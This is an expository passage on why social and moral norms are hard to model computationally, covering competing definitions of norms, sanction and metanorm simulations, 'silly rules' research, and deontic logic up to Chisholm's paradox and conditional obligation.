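# Why social and moral norms are hard to model computationally

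## What a social norm is and what a model of one has to do

Social norms are a group's shared rules about what its members may, must and must not do. Some are serious, such as the rules against theft and breaking promises. Others cover smaller matters, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. Many have no known author or written text, and a norm can shape behaviour without anyone having codified it (Setman and Kelly, 2020). Anthropologists, economists, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers study norms. Computer scientists have joined them, partly to simulate how groups behave and partly because a robot that works among people has to handle their norms.

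A computational model of a norm is a description exact enough for a computer to run or for a mathematician to draw results from. It may be a logical formula, a game with payoffs, a simulated population or a program trained on examples. Norms are hard to describe this exactly because scholars do not agree on what a norm is. *Mapping the Social-Norms Literature*, an overview of existing reviews, calls the theoretical work "at times contradictory". But Gelfand, Gavrilets and Nunn (2023), in *Norm Dynamics*, find that definitions across the disciplines share a concern with beliefs about what most people do and beliefs about what people should do. Psychologists speak of descriptive norms in the first case and injunctive norms in the second.

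### Two definitions

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) ask what an artificial agent would have to represent to follow human norms. Their working definition of a norm is an instruction to perform or refrain from an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow the instruction and enough of them demand that others follow it. They call the first condition prevalence and the second normative demand.

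Normative demand comes in degrees, since a community may frown on an act or forbid it outright. It usually rises and falls with prevalence, but Malle and colleagues treat the two separately because either can be strong while the other is weak. People sometimes keep demanding a practice that fewer and fewer of them follow, and a weakly demanded rule can still have wide compliance if people benefit from following it.

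How many members are "enough" remains open. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, agreement ranged from 94% for the most widely shared norm to 21% for the eighth. The number of norms in a scene therefore depends on where the cut-off is set between those figures. The study also measured which norms people stated, not how they behaved.

The definition concerns communities, so the paper also defines two terms for individuals. Someone has a representation of a norm if she knows that others follow it and demand that people follow it. She complies with the norm if she knows this and tries to follow the instruction for that reason. On this account, a man who sits silent in a library because he has nothing to say is not complying with the norm of silence.

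Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, starts from the individual instead. Take a behavioural rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests conflict although all could gain by cooperating. Game theorists call such a situation a mixed-motive game. The standard case is the prisoner's dilemma: two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a player who defects on a cooperator takes 4 and leaves the other with nothing. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who meet two conditions:

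1. Contingency: the person knows that R exists and that it applies to situations of type S.
2. Conditional preference: the person prefers to conform to R in those situations, provided that she holds both
   - (a) an empirical expectation, the belief that enough of P conforms to R in situations of type S, and
   - (b) a normative expectation, the belief that enough of P expects her to conform; or, in a stronger version (b′), that they expect it, prefer it and may sanction what she does.

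"Expects" in (b) implies obligation, so the person believes that others think she ought to conform, not just that they predict she will. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for a breach, from a frown to exclusion, though Bicchieri also counts rewards for compliance.

The most important part of a social norm is the conditional preference to follow it. Someone who divides a cake equally because of a norm would take the larger slice if she came to think that nobody else divided equally, or that nobody thought she should. People also differ in how much conformity they need to see before they join in.

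A norm can therefore exist while nobody acts on it. Bicchieri distinguishes conditional followers, who would conform if they held the right expectations, from followers, who hold those expectations and do conform. A rule needs only conditional followers to be a social norm. She also describes how the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, avoided situations in which their norm of reciprocity would apply. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them in debt, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid sharing. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have found few and missed the norm that explains the secrecy.

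### Four test cases

Malle and colleagues distinguish norms from widespread preferences with the example of putting milk in coffee, which many people do but do not demand of one another. Bicchieri's definition also excludes this preference, because milk drinkers would presumably keep taking milk if everyone else stopped, so their preference is not conditional on what others do. She treats habits the same way. She would brush her teeth even if most people stopped, and people in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because of the cold, whatever their neighbours expect.

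Queueing for coffee is a norm under either definition. People do it and demand it of others, and a customer who would like to go straight to the counter waits because the others are waiting and think he ought to. Queueing also differs from a value such as fairness, which applies to many kinds of action in many settings, while the queueing norm covers what a customer does at a counter. Authors use different labels, however. Gelfand and colleagues list waiting in line among "folkways", on the descriptive side of their division, and they call tooth-brushing a convention, whereas Bicchieri calls it a habit.

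The two definitions classify driving on one side of the road differently. Drivers follow the rule and demand that others follow it, which is enough to make it a norm for Malle and colleagues. For Bicchieri it is primarily a convention, a regularity that solves a coordination problem. Each person wants to do whatever the others do, and anyone who departs alone is worse off, so an empirical expectation is reason enough to conform. Bicchieri (2014) writes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that everyone wants to be safe, and that it is irrelevant whether all keep left or all keep right. By contrast, someone who jumps the queue for coffee benefits from breaking the rule, because he is served sooner.

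She concedes that the distinction between conventions and social norms blurs in practice. People blame a reckless driver for endangering others, for example, and she expects conventions of this sort to become full social norms. Her formal definition does not obviously allow this change, because it restricts social norms to mixed-motive situations. One could argue that a driver in a hurry has something to gain by breaking the rule, so interests do conflict.

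Which side of the road to drive on is also a matter of law. The state sets out a law explicitly, specifies whom it binds and attaches formal penalties. A social norm is informal and much less specific about when it applies and what happens when someone breaks it. A rule can be both a law and a social norm, and Setman and Kelly use this one as their example.

The fourth case is a rule that most people privately reject but believe others support, a situation psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In Bicchieri's example, most women in a community dislike wearing a veil, but each believes the others think she ought to wear one. They all comply, and each may read the others' compliance as religious conviction. The rule is still a social norm by the definition in *The Rules We Live By*, which requires only that people hold both expectations, whether or not they are true.

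Whether the veil rule is a norm under Malle and colleagues' definition depends on what "demand" means. If demanding means saying and doing things that press others to conform, the rule is a norm for as long as people keep up appearances. If it means sincerely wanting others to conform, the rule is not a norm, even if everyone complies. The evidence that Malle and colleagues would have an agent collect (exhortations, warnings, the intensity of sanctions) favours the first reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports a rival definition from Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, on which a principle is a norm only if a significant proportion of the group holds attitudes that support it and a significant proportion knows this. If hardly anyone supports the veil rule, it fails both conditions, so this definition gives the opposite verdict to Bicchieri's.

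People often misjudge what others in their group think. In the early 1970s, every landlord interviewed in Oregon said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords estimated that only 50% of other landlords would. A model built from the landlords' own opinions would describe a different norm from one built from their beliefs about one another. Which norm governed a couple's chances of finding a flat is a separate question, and the answer could change quickly once the landlords told one another their views.

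### Where the definitions disagree

These verdicts reflect a disagreement about what a norm consists of. Malle and colleagues treat a norm as a fact about what a community does and demands, which an individual can be right or wrong about. Bicchieri holds that a norm consists of individuals' beliefs and preferences, and would vanish if they stopped having them. In *Social Norms and Social Practices*, Lawless uses Bicchieri's theory as his example of an approach he considers unsustainable, because it makes individual attitudes more basic than norms.

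The two definitions count different rules as norms. For Bicchieri, a norm can still exist after people stop following it, whereas for Malle and colleagues a rule that too few people follow is no longer a norm. Bicchieri's definition also excludes rules that people would follow whatever others did, so it leaves out moral rules, though how far these are a separate kind is disputed. Malle and colleagues' definition includes such rules if the community follows and demands them.

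Malle and colleagues and Bicchieri are closer to each other on sanctions than to much of the literature, because neither account requires sanctions for a norm to exist. Malle and colleagues deliberately leave them out, since a norm that a community had never needed sanctions to uphold would still be a norm. Bicchieri includes them as an option in condition (b′), because some people conform only if they may be sanctioned for a breach, while others accept the expectation as legitimate and need no threat. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the sociologist James Coleman instead make sanctions part of what a norm is. Axelrod holds that a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish them when they do not. Coleman holds that a norm coincides with a set of sanctions that direct behaviour.

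The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several objections to this view. Anthropologists have described social norms that involve no sanctions. People often follow norms even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. The repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model that Axelrod and Coleman favour, also has a problem. Defection is both the offence and the penalty, so neither a person who sees only the moves nor a program that learns only from behaviour can tell a breach from a punishment.

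Sanctions still matter. In her later chapter, Bicchieri remarks that social norms may not exist without sanctions of some kind, including internal ones, which she ties to guilt and shame. But a cause that usually sustains a norm need not be part of its definition. If we leave sanctions out of the definition, the two accounts are compatible enough to use together. A social norm is a rule that enough members of a group follow, and demand that one another follow, in a kind of situation. Empirical and normative expectations are the beliefs that usually keep them following it.

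### Four jobs for a model

One purpose of computational models of norms is to explain why a norm exists and lasts. Gelfand and colleagues describe two families of such models. In game-theoretic models, individuals pursue payoffs, and a norm becomes stable because deviating would reduce their payoffs too much. In models of social influence, people revise their opinions through discussion until the group converges or splits. Explanations of norms can compete. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, contrast Bicchieri's account, based on self-fulfilling expectations, with an approach that starts from the psychological mechanisms by which people acquire and pass on norms.

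A model of a norm may record which actions a group requires, forbids or permits, in which contexts, and how strongly. It may predict people's judgements, such as how acceptable they would find laughing in a library. Or it may select what a robot or a simulated person does next.

A model that does one of these jobs well may still fail at the others. Bicchieri's account explains that a norm of reciprocity is stable because people expect one another to return favours, and acting on that belief confirms it. By the same reasoning, a state in which nobody trusts or reciprocates is also stable, so the account does not determine what the norm will be. Her definition is a "rational reconstruction", which should yield testable predictions about when people conform without describing how they deliberate. *Norms, preferences, and conditional behavior* (Bicchieri, 2010), a reply to critics, separately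 discusses how game theory should represent norms and what we should learn from models of how norms emerge.

A complete list of a library's rules is useless to an agent that cannot recognise a library. Malle and colleagues add that an agent that compared every action it considered with every norm it held could soon face a "computational explosion". One of their remedies is to limit the agent to a few contexts, as with a robot that clears tables in a cafeteria. Such a robot might behave correctly without any account of why people queue or any way to predict what they would think of a joke at a funeral.

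In people, too, conduct can differ from moral judgement. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere reported that anti-Chinese attitudes were widespread in the United States, although the behaviour he witnessed was tolerant. Bicchieri begins her book with an imagined culture where many people condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. She says that one probably couldn't predict whether a person would pay a bribe from the fact that they condemn corruption. A model that reproduced everyone's moral opinions in that culture would give wrong predictions of their behaviour, and an agent that copied their behaviour would act in ways that many of them condemn.

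### Situation, society and period

Any model of a social norm has to account for how judgments of the same act vary with setting, culture and period. Someone who lights a cigarette alone on a beach bothers nobody, but may break a norm by doing so at a crowded restaurant table. In one culture the other diners might object at once, while in another the host might have passed the cigarettes round, making it polite to light one. Judgments can also change over time in the same place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives smoking in public without asking permission as an example of well-established behaviour that became unacceptable.

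Context, culture and change are three separate sources of variation. Both definitions include context, which is C for Malle and colleagues and S for Bicchieri. Both also account for culture by tying a norm to a particular community or population, and Bicchieri states outright that a rule can be a social norm for one population and not for another. Neither accounts for change over time, because the conditions hold or fail at a given moment. Bicchieri herself calls game-theoretic accounts "inescapably static" insofar as they describe norms as equilibria, patterns of behaviour from which no one gains by departing alone. A model that adopts either definition unchanged can represent that a norm holds now, but it needs a further mechanism to explain how the norm arose or predict when it will break down.

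## How norms sustain order, and why they can sustain almost any rule

Many norms govern situations in which each person gains by holding back, but everyone is worse off if they all do. Economists study such situations with the public goods game. In one version, five people each start with 10 and can put it into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all five, including any who gave nothing. If everyone contributes, the pot of 50 becomes 100 and each person ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10.

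Each person nevertheless does better by keeping her money. If she contributes her 10, it becomes 20 in the pot and she gets back a fifth of that, which is 4, so she loses 6 however many of the others contribute. If the other four contribute, she ends with 26 if she keeps her 10 and 20 if she contributes it.

A norm of contributing changes the calculation if people who hold back can expect a sanction. Contributing becomes the better choice once the expected sanction (its size multiplied by its probability) exceeds 6. A penalty of 14 that falls on half of all offenders is enough, since its expected value is 7, but a penalty of 10 with the same odds comes to only 5. Coldness from the other players is also enough if she would give up more than 6 to avoid it.

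When everyone expects the sanction, universal contribution is an equilibrium, since anyone who alone refuses to contribute loses. But universal refusal can also be an equilibrium in the same group if nobody would sanction a refusal, since a lone contributor then loses 6. The rules are the same in both cases, and only the players' expectations of one another differ.

The same calculation applies to rules that do no good. Suppose the same five people demand that everyone arrive in a green hat, which costs 5 and benefits nobody. A player who expects to lose 7 for arriving without one will buy the hat. The sanction that made her contribute to the pot would make her perform any pointless act that cost her less than 6.

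### Who pays for the sanctions

A sanction usually has drawbacks for the person who imposes it too, even if they are only an awkward moment or the risk of retaliation. Suppose a sanction costs its target 7 and the person who imposes it 2, and one of the five players doesn't contribute his 10. If a sanction now would make him contribute next time, each of the others would get 4 from his contribution. A player who pays 2 to sanction him would gain 2 overall. The other three would gain 4 without paying, so each of the four would rather someone else imposed the sanction. In a group of fifty, one more contribution brings each member only 0.40, so nobody gains by paying 2 for it.

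Sanctioning is therefore itself a public good, and people can free-ride on it, which theorists call the second-order problem. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), punishers may spread at first if they gain more than they lose by punishing, but they cannot exceed a modest share of the population because people who cooperate without punishing can exploit those who do both.

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that people in laboratory games punish others even in one-shot interactions, where a punisher cannot hope for better treatment later from the person she punishes. Bowles and Gintis, in *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, explore the hypothesis that many humans are predisposed to punish those who violate norms that benefit the group, even when punishing leaves them worse off than other members. Researchers dispute how much this matters outside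 the laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in experiments, but argues that neither the ethnographic record of punishment without a central authority nor the history of institutions for managing shared resources supports the claim that it does so outside them.

Guala's doubts concern punishment that leaves the punisher worse off, but many sanctions may barely do so. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much enforcement is very simple. People tend to like what is familiar, and unexpected events worsen their mood. Someone who sees unfamiliar behaviour therefore feels bad and is more likely to be unfriendly to the person responsible, without any plan to uphold a rule. The paper supports this partly with experiments in which unrelated videos changed people's moods, and angry people punished more than happy ones. If this account is right,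 it explains why people lose so little by enforcing norms. Enforcement would also depend on how unusual an act is, not on whether it does harm, so it would protect the rule about the green hat as readily as the rule about the common pot.

Groups can also punish cheats collectively, so that no single member bears the whole burden, as in a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Samuel Bowles reported in Scientific American.

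Sanctioning is also less of a burden than contributing, because a contributor gives up 6 in every round, whereas a sanctioner loses something only when somebody breaks the rule. When nearly everyone complies, people who are willing to sanction lose almost nothing, so a slight extra incentive might keep them willing. A metanorm, which is a norm about how to respond to those who break norms or fail to sanction them, could supply that incentive. A player who expects to lose 7 for ignoring a free rider will give up 2 to sanction the free rider. But someone would then have to sanction anyone who lets that player off for failing to do so, and this regress has no obvious end. Metanorms also vary substantially between societies, as *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out.

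### Axelrod's two games

In 1986 Robert Axelrod, whose definition of a norm includes punishment, tested whether metanorms could solve the problem. He simulated populations in which successful strategies leave more copies of themselves. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, Galan and Izquierdo (2005) reimplemented his two games and examined them in much more detail.

The norms game has 20 agents, and in each round every agent gets one chance to defect. A defector gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. The program draws S, the chance that any given agent will see the defection, at random between 0 and 1, and the agent knows S before deciding. An agent's strategy consists of two traits, boldness and vengefulness, each with one of eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. An agent defects if its boldness is greater than S. If it sees someone else defect, it punishes the defector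 with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The punished defector loses 9 points, and the punisher loses 2.

After four rounds the program replaces the population. Agents that score at least one standard deviation above the average leave two copies, those at least one standard deviation below leave none, and the rest leave one. Small random mutations alter the copies.

Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations, with three completely different outcomes. He still concluded that populations would spend most of their time with high boldness and low vengefulness, meaning the norm would collapse. In a population with many defectors, an agent that punishes them all loses 2 points each time, while each defector is punished only for its own offence. Vengeful agents therefore tend to score lower and leave fewer copies. Once few of them remain, bold agents can defect safely and prosper.

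In the metanorms game, agents can also punish anyone who sees a defection and doesn't punish it. The punished agent again loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2, and each of the 18 other agents notices the failure to punish with the same probability S. An agent's vengefulness governs both kinds of punishment. The norm became established in all five of Axelrod's runs, and he concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

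Galan and Izquierdo ran each game 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. In the norms game, the norm almost always collapsed, as Axelrod had concluded. In the metanorms game, the norm was in place in nearly every run after 100 generations, as Axelrod had found, but over many more generations it usually collapsed too. The starting conditions don't affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can take a population from any state to any other.

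The norm's success leads to its collapse. When every agent is fully vengeful, evolution favours agents that defect only if S is below 4/169, or about 2.4%. A defector gains 3 and takes 1 from each rival, a relative gain of 4. If all 19 others see and punish it, it loses 171 while each of them spends 2, a relative loss of 169. The few defections that still occur are therefore rarely seen, and so are failures to punish them. With S at 1%, an agent that lets a defection pass faces an expected penalty of 18 × 0.01 × 9 = 1.62, which is less than the 2 it would spend on punishing, so forgiving agents begin to do better. Vengefulness can also drift downwards by chance during long spells without defection, when it doesn't affect earnings. When bold agents reappear, too few others are left to punish them.

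Galan and Izquierdo then changed details of the metanorms game that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily.

| Change to the metanorms game | What happens to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate of 0.1% instead of 1% | It collapses much sooner, and recovery is rarer |
| A tenth of the cost and penalty for punishing non-punishers | It collapses quickly and stays down |
| A gain of 10 from defecting instead of 3 | It holds in almost all runs |
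| Copies go to the better earner of two agents drawn at random | It collapses quickly, and in the long run almost certainly |

Galan and Izquierdo consider the reduced penalties more realistic than Axelrod's. Under his payoffs, an agent could lose up to 3,078 in one round for failing to punish, while defecting gained it 3. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who comes late to a meeting but seldom at colleagues who did not complain about the lateness.

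A larger gain from defecting helps sustain the norm, although a stronger temptation might be expected to weaken it. When agents have more to gain they take more risks, so others see more defections and can also see who ignores them. Vengefulness then stays high because agents use it constantly. Galan and Izquierdo add that this depends on a strong link between the two kinds of punishment. If agents could follow the norm without enforcing it, those that did so would avoid what enforcers lose by punishing, and would gradually take over.

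This limits what Axelrod's simulation can show about real norms, though they do not intend it as a criticism of him, since he lacked the computing power to run such tests in 1986. Metanorms can uphold a norm under some assumptions about payoffs and imitation but fail under others that seem equally reasonable. Nobody measured which assumptions hold in an actual group.

### "Or anything else"

In the metanorms game, as Galan and Izquierdo remark, agents' only reason to punish a defector is to avoid being punished themselves. That reason would be just as strong if the defection harmed nobody. Boyd and Richerson (1992) made the general point in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. They considered "moralistic" strategies of following a rule, punishing those who break it, and punishing those who fail to punish. If punishment hurts enough, such a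 strategy can be stable once it is common, whether or not the rule benefits the group.

Suppose all five players in the green hat example follow a moralistic strategy, with the same numbers as before. A player who comes bareheaded saves 5 but loses at least 7, and one who wears the hat but ignores a bareheaded neighbour saves 2 but loses at least 7. So no player gains by abandoning the strategy alone, even though all five would be 5 better off without the rule.

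Game theorists know a broader version of this result as the folk theorem. When the same people interact repeatedly and care enough about the future, nearly any pattern of behaviour can be an equilibrium, as long as each person gets more from it than she could guarantee herself if the others worked against her. Choosing among so many equilibria is a standard difficulty in game theory, known as the equilibrium selection problem.

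For anyone who wants to model norms, the argument runs as follows:

1. Sanctions hold norms in place.
2. Sanctions can hold almost any content in place.
3. So the payoffs of a situation do not fix which norm a group has.
4. So a model of a group's norms needs information about the group's history or its observed behaviour.

The first step does not hold for every norm, since people need no threat to follow conventions or rules they accept as legitimate. These exceptions do not help predict a norm's content, however, because another convention would often work equally well and people can accept many different rules as legitimate.

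Norms can sustain almost any rule, with two limits. Sanctions alone cannot sustain a rule if people lose more by complying than they expect to lose from being sanctioned. For example, a sanction of 7 cannot sustain a rule that requires a hat that costs 8. People must also be able to see breaches, at least some of the time.

Sanctions are themselves payoffs, so a model that included them would show what each person should do. This does not undermine the third step, because the sanctions are what differs between a group that demands green hats and one that does not, and a modeller has to observe the group to know them.

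A norm's content can come from its history rather than from present payoffs. In the experiments of *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, people passed information along a chain, each teaching the next. The first participants learned only that an action was inadvisable, such as eating poisonous berries. By the fourth generation, participants reliably inferred that the action was forbidden and that others would punish it. Teachers increasingly gave orders without explanation ("Don't eat the purple berries!"), and learners tended to take such orders as a sign of a prohibition. The effect appeared in five scenarios. The chains were short and the setting artificial, but they show how advice can become a norm while the reason for it is lost. If the berries later lost their poison, a newcomer who studied only their effects on health could not predict the rule.

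### Whether competition and human nature narrow the choice

Even if the mathematics is right, real norms may not be arbitrary, because only a few of the kinds that are possible in theory may survive. Groups compete, and a group that wastes its members' resources on useless rules may lose members or wars to its neighbours, or end up copying them. People everywhere also want to avoid hunger and injury and keep their children safe, so they will resist rules that threaten these goals and willingly enforce rules that protect them.

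The objection is strongest for rules that seriously harm the group following them. A group with a norm of burning half of each harvest would probably not last long beside groups without that norm. A modeller can therefore reasonably expect any society to have some rule against unprovoked violence, even before observing that society.

But competition between groups does not always favour one useful rule over another. Suppose the five players excuse their oldest member from contributing. The other four end with 16 each and she ends with 26, so everyone has more than the 10 they would have had if nobody contributed. A rule that excuses the youngest member produces the same total of 90. If competition depends on what groups produce, it cannot favour either rule, although the choice matters a great deal to the oldest and youngest members.

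Competition also acts on all of a group's norms together. Members of a group with both the contribution rule and the green hat rule end with 15 each, which is still more than the 10 that members of a group with neither rule have. If the less successful group copies all of the other's norms, it adopts the green hat rule along with the contribution rule.

Shared human concerns have a similar limit. They may explain why every society has rules about food, but not which foods each society forbids. The objection therefore rules out many burdensome or harmful norms, but it does not let anyone work out a group's particular rules from its situation. Surveys are needed to establish how much norms actually differ. A group can also move from one equilibrium to another when enough of its members revise their expectations at once.

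### Silly rules

Competition least constrains rules that impose little burden and achieve nothing directly. Such rules are common. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, note that most cultures prohibit certain foods and that almost all societies have rules about clothing, language and gestures. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule silly if one person's compliance brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. Important rules, such as speed limits, do bring such a benefit, because compliance makes other people safer. The label refers only to material effects, so a silly rule may still mean a great deal to the people who follow it.

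One example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a fire and keep the finished arrows warm in smoke. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine foraging trips but used only nine of them, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes his arrows 2.3 metres long, when other men's are at most 1.7, and decorates them with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. This treatment suggests that the group has a norm about how arrows should be made. An observer could not have learned this from the arrows alone, and might have taken much of the work for inefficiency or habit.

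Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules benefit a group indirectly, by showing whether enforcement works. Important rules protect people only if bystanders will step in, and nobody can be sure how many would. Each time someone could break a dress code, members can find out with little at stake.

In their model, each interaction involves a potential victim and a bystander, who both belong to a group, and an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 when he does not. If the rule is silly, her payoff is 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they would punish. Members do not know what share of the group are punishers, but they learn about it from each interaction, and they may leave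 for good and receive nothing from then on. Ignoring the loss from signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers.

Silly interactions add to the important ones rather than replacing them, so when 90% of interactions are silly, members take part in nine silly interactions for each important one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, a member loses less and less from not knowing the share of punishers as the proportion of silly interactions approaches 100%. She can watch as many harmless cases as she needs before much depends on her estimate of that share.

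They then simulated 1,000 groups of 100 members under different conditions. In the first simulation, 60% of members were punishers, and everyone began with a confident and accurate estimate of that share, as if they had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Silly rules only did harm here. When signalling cost 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout. An average member expects to gain 0.1 from each important interaction, because she is the victim half the time and gains an average of 0.2 when she is. With nine silly interactions for each important one, a punisher spends 0.2 on signals to earn that 0.1.

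In the second simulation, the share of punishers was still 60% and members still started with that estimate, but they were less confident of it. The estimate had the weight of only two observations instead of 50, so one encounter with a non-punisher would lower it to 40%, below the point at which membership is worthwhile. If the burden of signalling was low enough, groups with many silly rules coped far better with this uncertainty. About 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising.

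In the third simulation, the share of punishers really had fallen, to 40%, so members were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules broke up after a few time steps, while the others took much longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the quick collapse as a success because members did not stay in a group that had stopped protecting them.

These results depend on the assumption that each member of the simulated group punishes either every breach or none, so someone who enforces the dress code will also enforce the rule against theft. If real people are strict about clothes and lenient about theft, or the other way round, they would learn much less about the enforcement of important rules from seeing silly ones enforced, and might be misled. The simulation also assumes that everyone already knows the rules.

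Köster and colleagues studied agents that had to learn everything by trial and error. They used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs act in a shared environment and each adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents struggled to learn which berry had made them ill. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it. The punishment gave them another reason to avoid the berry, even if they had not connected it with the illness.

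When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, overall returns rose further, even though agents now faced punishment for eating it. Köster and colleagues attribute this to pointless rules, which can help agents learn to enforce and comply with norms in general and so handle the useful rule better. The benefit here is a skill the agents acquire, whereas in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model it is information about others.

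The researchers introduced the taboo in the berry experiment themselves, so the experiment shows that an arbitrary rule can help a group that has one, but not how a group would come to adopt it or which berry it would choose. Any harmless berry might have worked. If silly rules are useful in this way, competition between groups might favour having some of them, but their content would be no easier to predict.

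Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect two errors from a program that learns a group's norms without distinguishing silly rules from important ones. First, it might assume that both kinds vary equally between places. Important rules should vary only for a reason, while silly rules can vary without one, so a program that has learned one town's traffic and clothing rules should be more confident about the traffic rules in the next town. Second, it might treat every enforced rule as equally valuable to people, and so compromise on safety as readily as on dress when it could not follow every rule.

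The second recommendation has to allow for cases like the Awá, who shun a man over the length and colour of his arrows. If a program always sacrificed the silly rule, it might do no material harm, but people might still refuse to deal with it. It also cannot work out silly rules in advance from their purpose, so it has to infer them from how a group behaves. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses invented norms to test this ability in language models, which are systems trained on large amounts of text.

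## Norms written as formal rules

Someone who knows a group's norms still has to record them in a usable form. One approach is to write each norm as a formula, so that a person or a program can work out what follows from it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a practical reason for doing so: an agent has to refer to norms to justify an action it is blamed for. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* adds that an agent without explicit norms cannot represent a conflict between them, only a choice of action.

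### Deontic logic

Deontic logic is the logic of "ought" and "may". In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace the field to a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright and say it began as a special case of modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The basic operator of deontic logic is O, and Op means "it ought to be that p", where p is any statement. The other categories are defined using O. An act is forbidden if omitting it is obligatory (O¬p, where ¬ means "not"), and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬O¬p). It is optional if both doing it and omitting it are permitted.

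The best-known system, standard deontic logic, includes two principles that matter here:

- Distribution: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case.
- Consistency: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

One way to picture the system is as a set of possible worlds. A world is ideal if everyone in it does everything they ought to. Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. The consistency principle means that at least one ideal world exists.

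Logic concerns which statements are true if others are, but an instruction such as "be quiet" is neither true nor false, so a logic of norms may seem odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* begins its list of challenges to the standard system with this puzzle about "the very idea of a deontic logic". The puzzle is fairly easy to answer if the aim is to model a group's norms. The sentence "In this library, visitors ought to be quiet" describes what a group demands, so it can be true or false.

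### Chisholm's paradox

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm found four ordinary sentences that standard deontic logic cannot represent correctly. Here g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t stands for "Jones tells them he is coming".

1. Jones ought to go: Og.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O¬t.
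4. He does not go: ¬g.

The sentences seem perfectly compatible. Jones should help and announce himself, but if he isn't going to help, he shouldn't leave his neighbours waiting for him. The logic nevertheless produces a contradiction:

- By distribution, sentence 2 gives Og → Ot. Together with sentence 1, this gives Ot, so Jones ought to tell them.
- Sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, so Jones ought not to tell them.
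- Ot and O¬t together violate the consistency principle.

Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only when someone has violated another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives examples such as the duty to apologise to a friend you have hurt or to pay a fine on a late library book. A metanorm that requires people to punish offenders also applies only after someone has broken a rule. A logic that fails on contrary-to-duty obligations therefore cannot describe how a group enforces its norms.

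The simplest fix is to write sentences 2 and 3 in the same form, but either way of doing this makes one of them redundant. If sentence 2 becomes g → Ot, it follows from the fact that Jones does not go, because standard logic counts any "if" statement with a false condition as true. On the same grounds, "if Jones goes, he ought to burn down their barn" would be true. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from sentence 1, because Jones goes in every ideal world, so the condition is never met there.

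Another option is to give up the consistency principle, which some philosophers reject anyway because they believe in genuine moral dilemmas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does not help much. The contradictory duties remain, and in standard systems any such pair makes everything obligatory, a result logicians call normative explosion. If Jones ought to tell and ought not to tell, then every ideal world contains a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. Even without this explosion, Og and O¬t combine into O(g ∧ ¬t), a duty to turn up unannounced, which sentence 2 was meant to rule out.

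### Conditional obligation

A better repair changes the operator. In dyadic deontic logic, O takes two statements, and O(q/p) means that q ought to be the case given p. On one common reading, we rank the possible outcomes and look only at those in which p holds. O(q/p) is true if q holds in the best of them. For Jones, a plausible ranking is:

| Rank | What Jones does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Goes, having told them he is coming |
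| 2 | Goes without telling them |
| 3 | Stays at home and says nothing |
| 4 | Tells them he is coming and stays at home |

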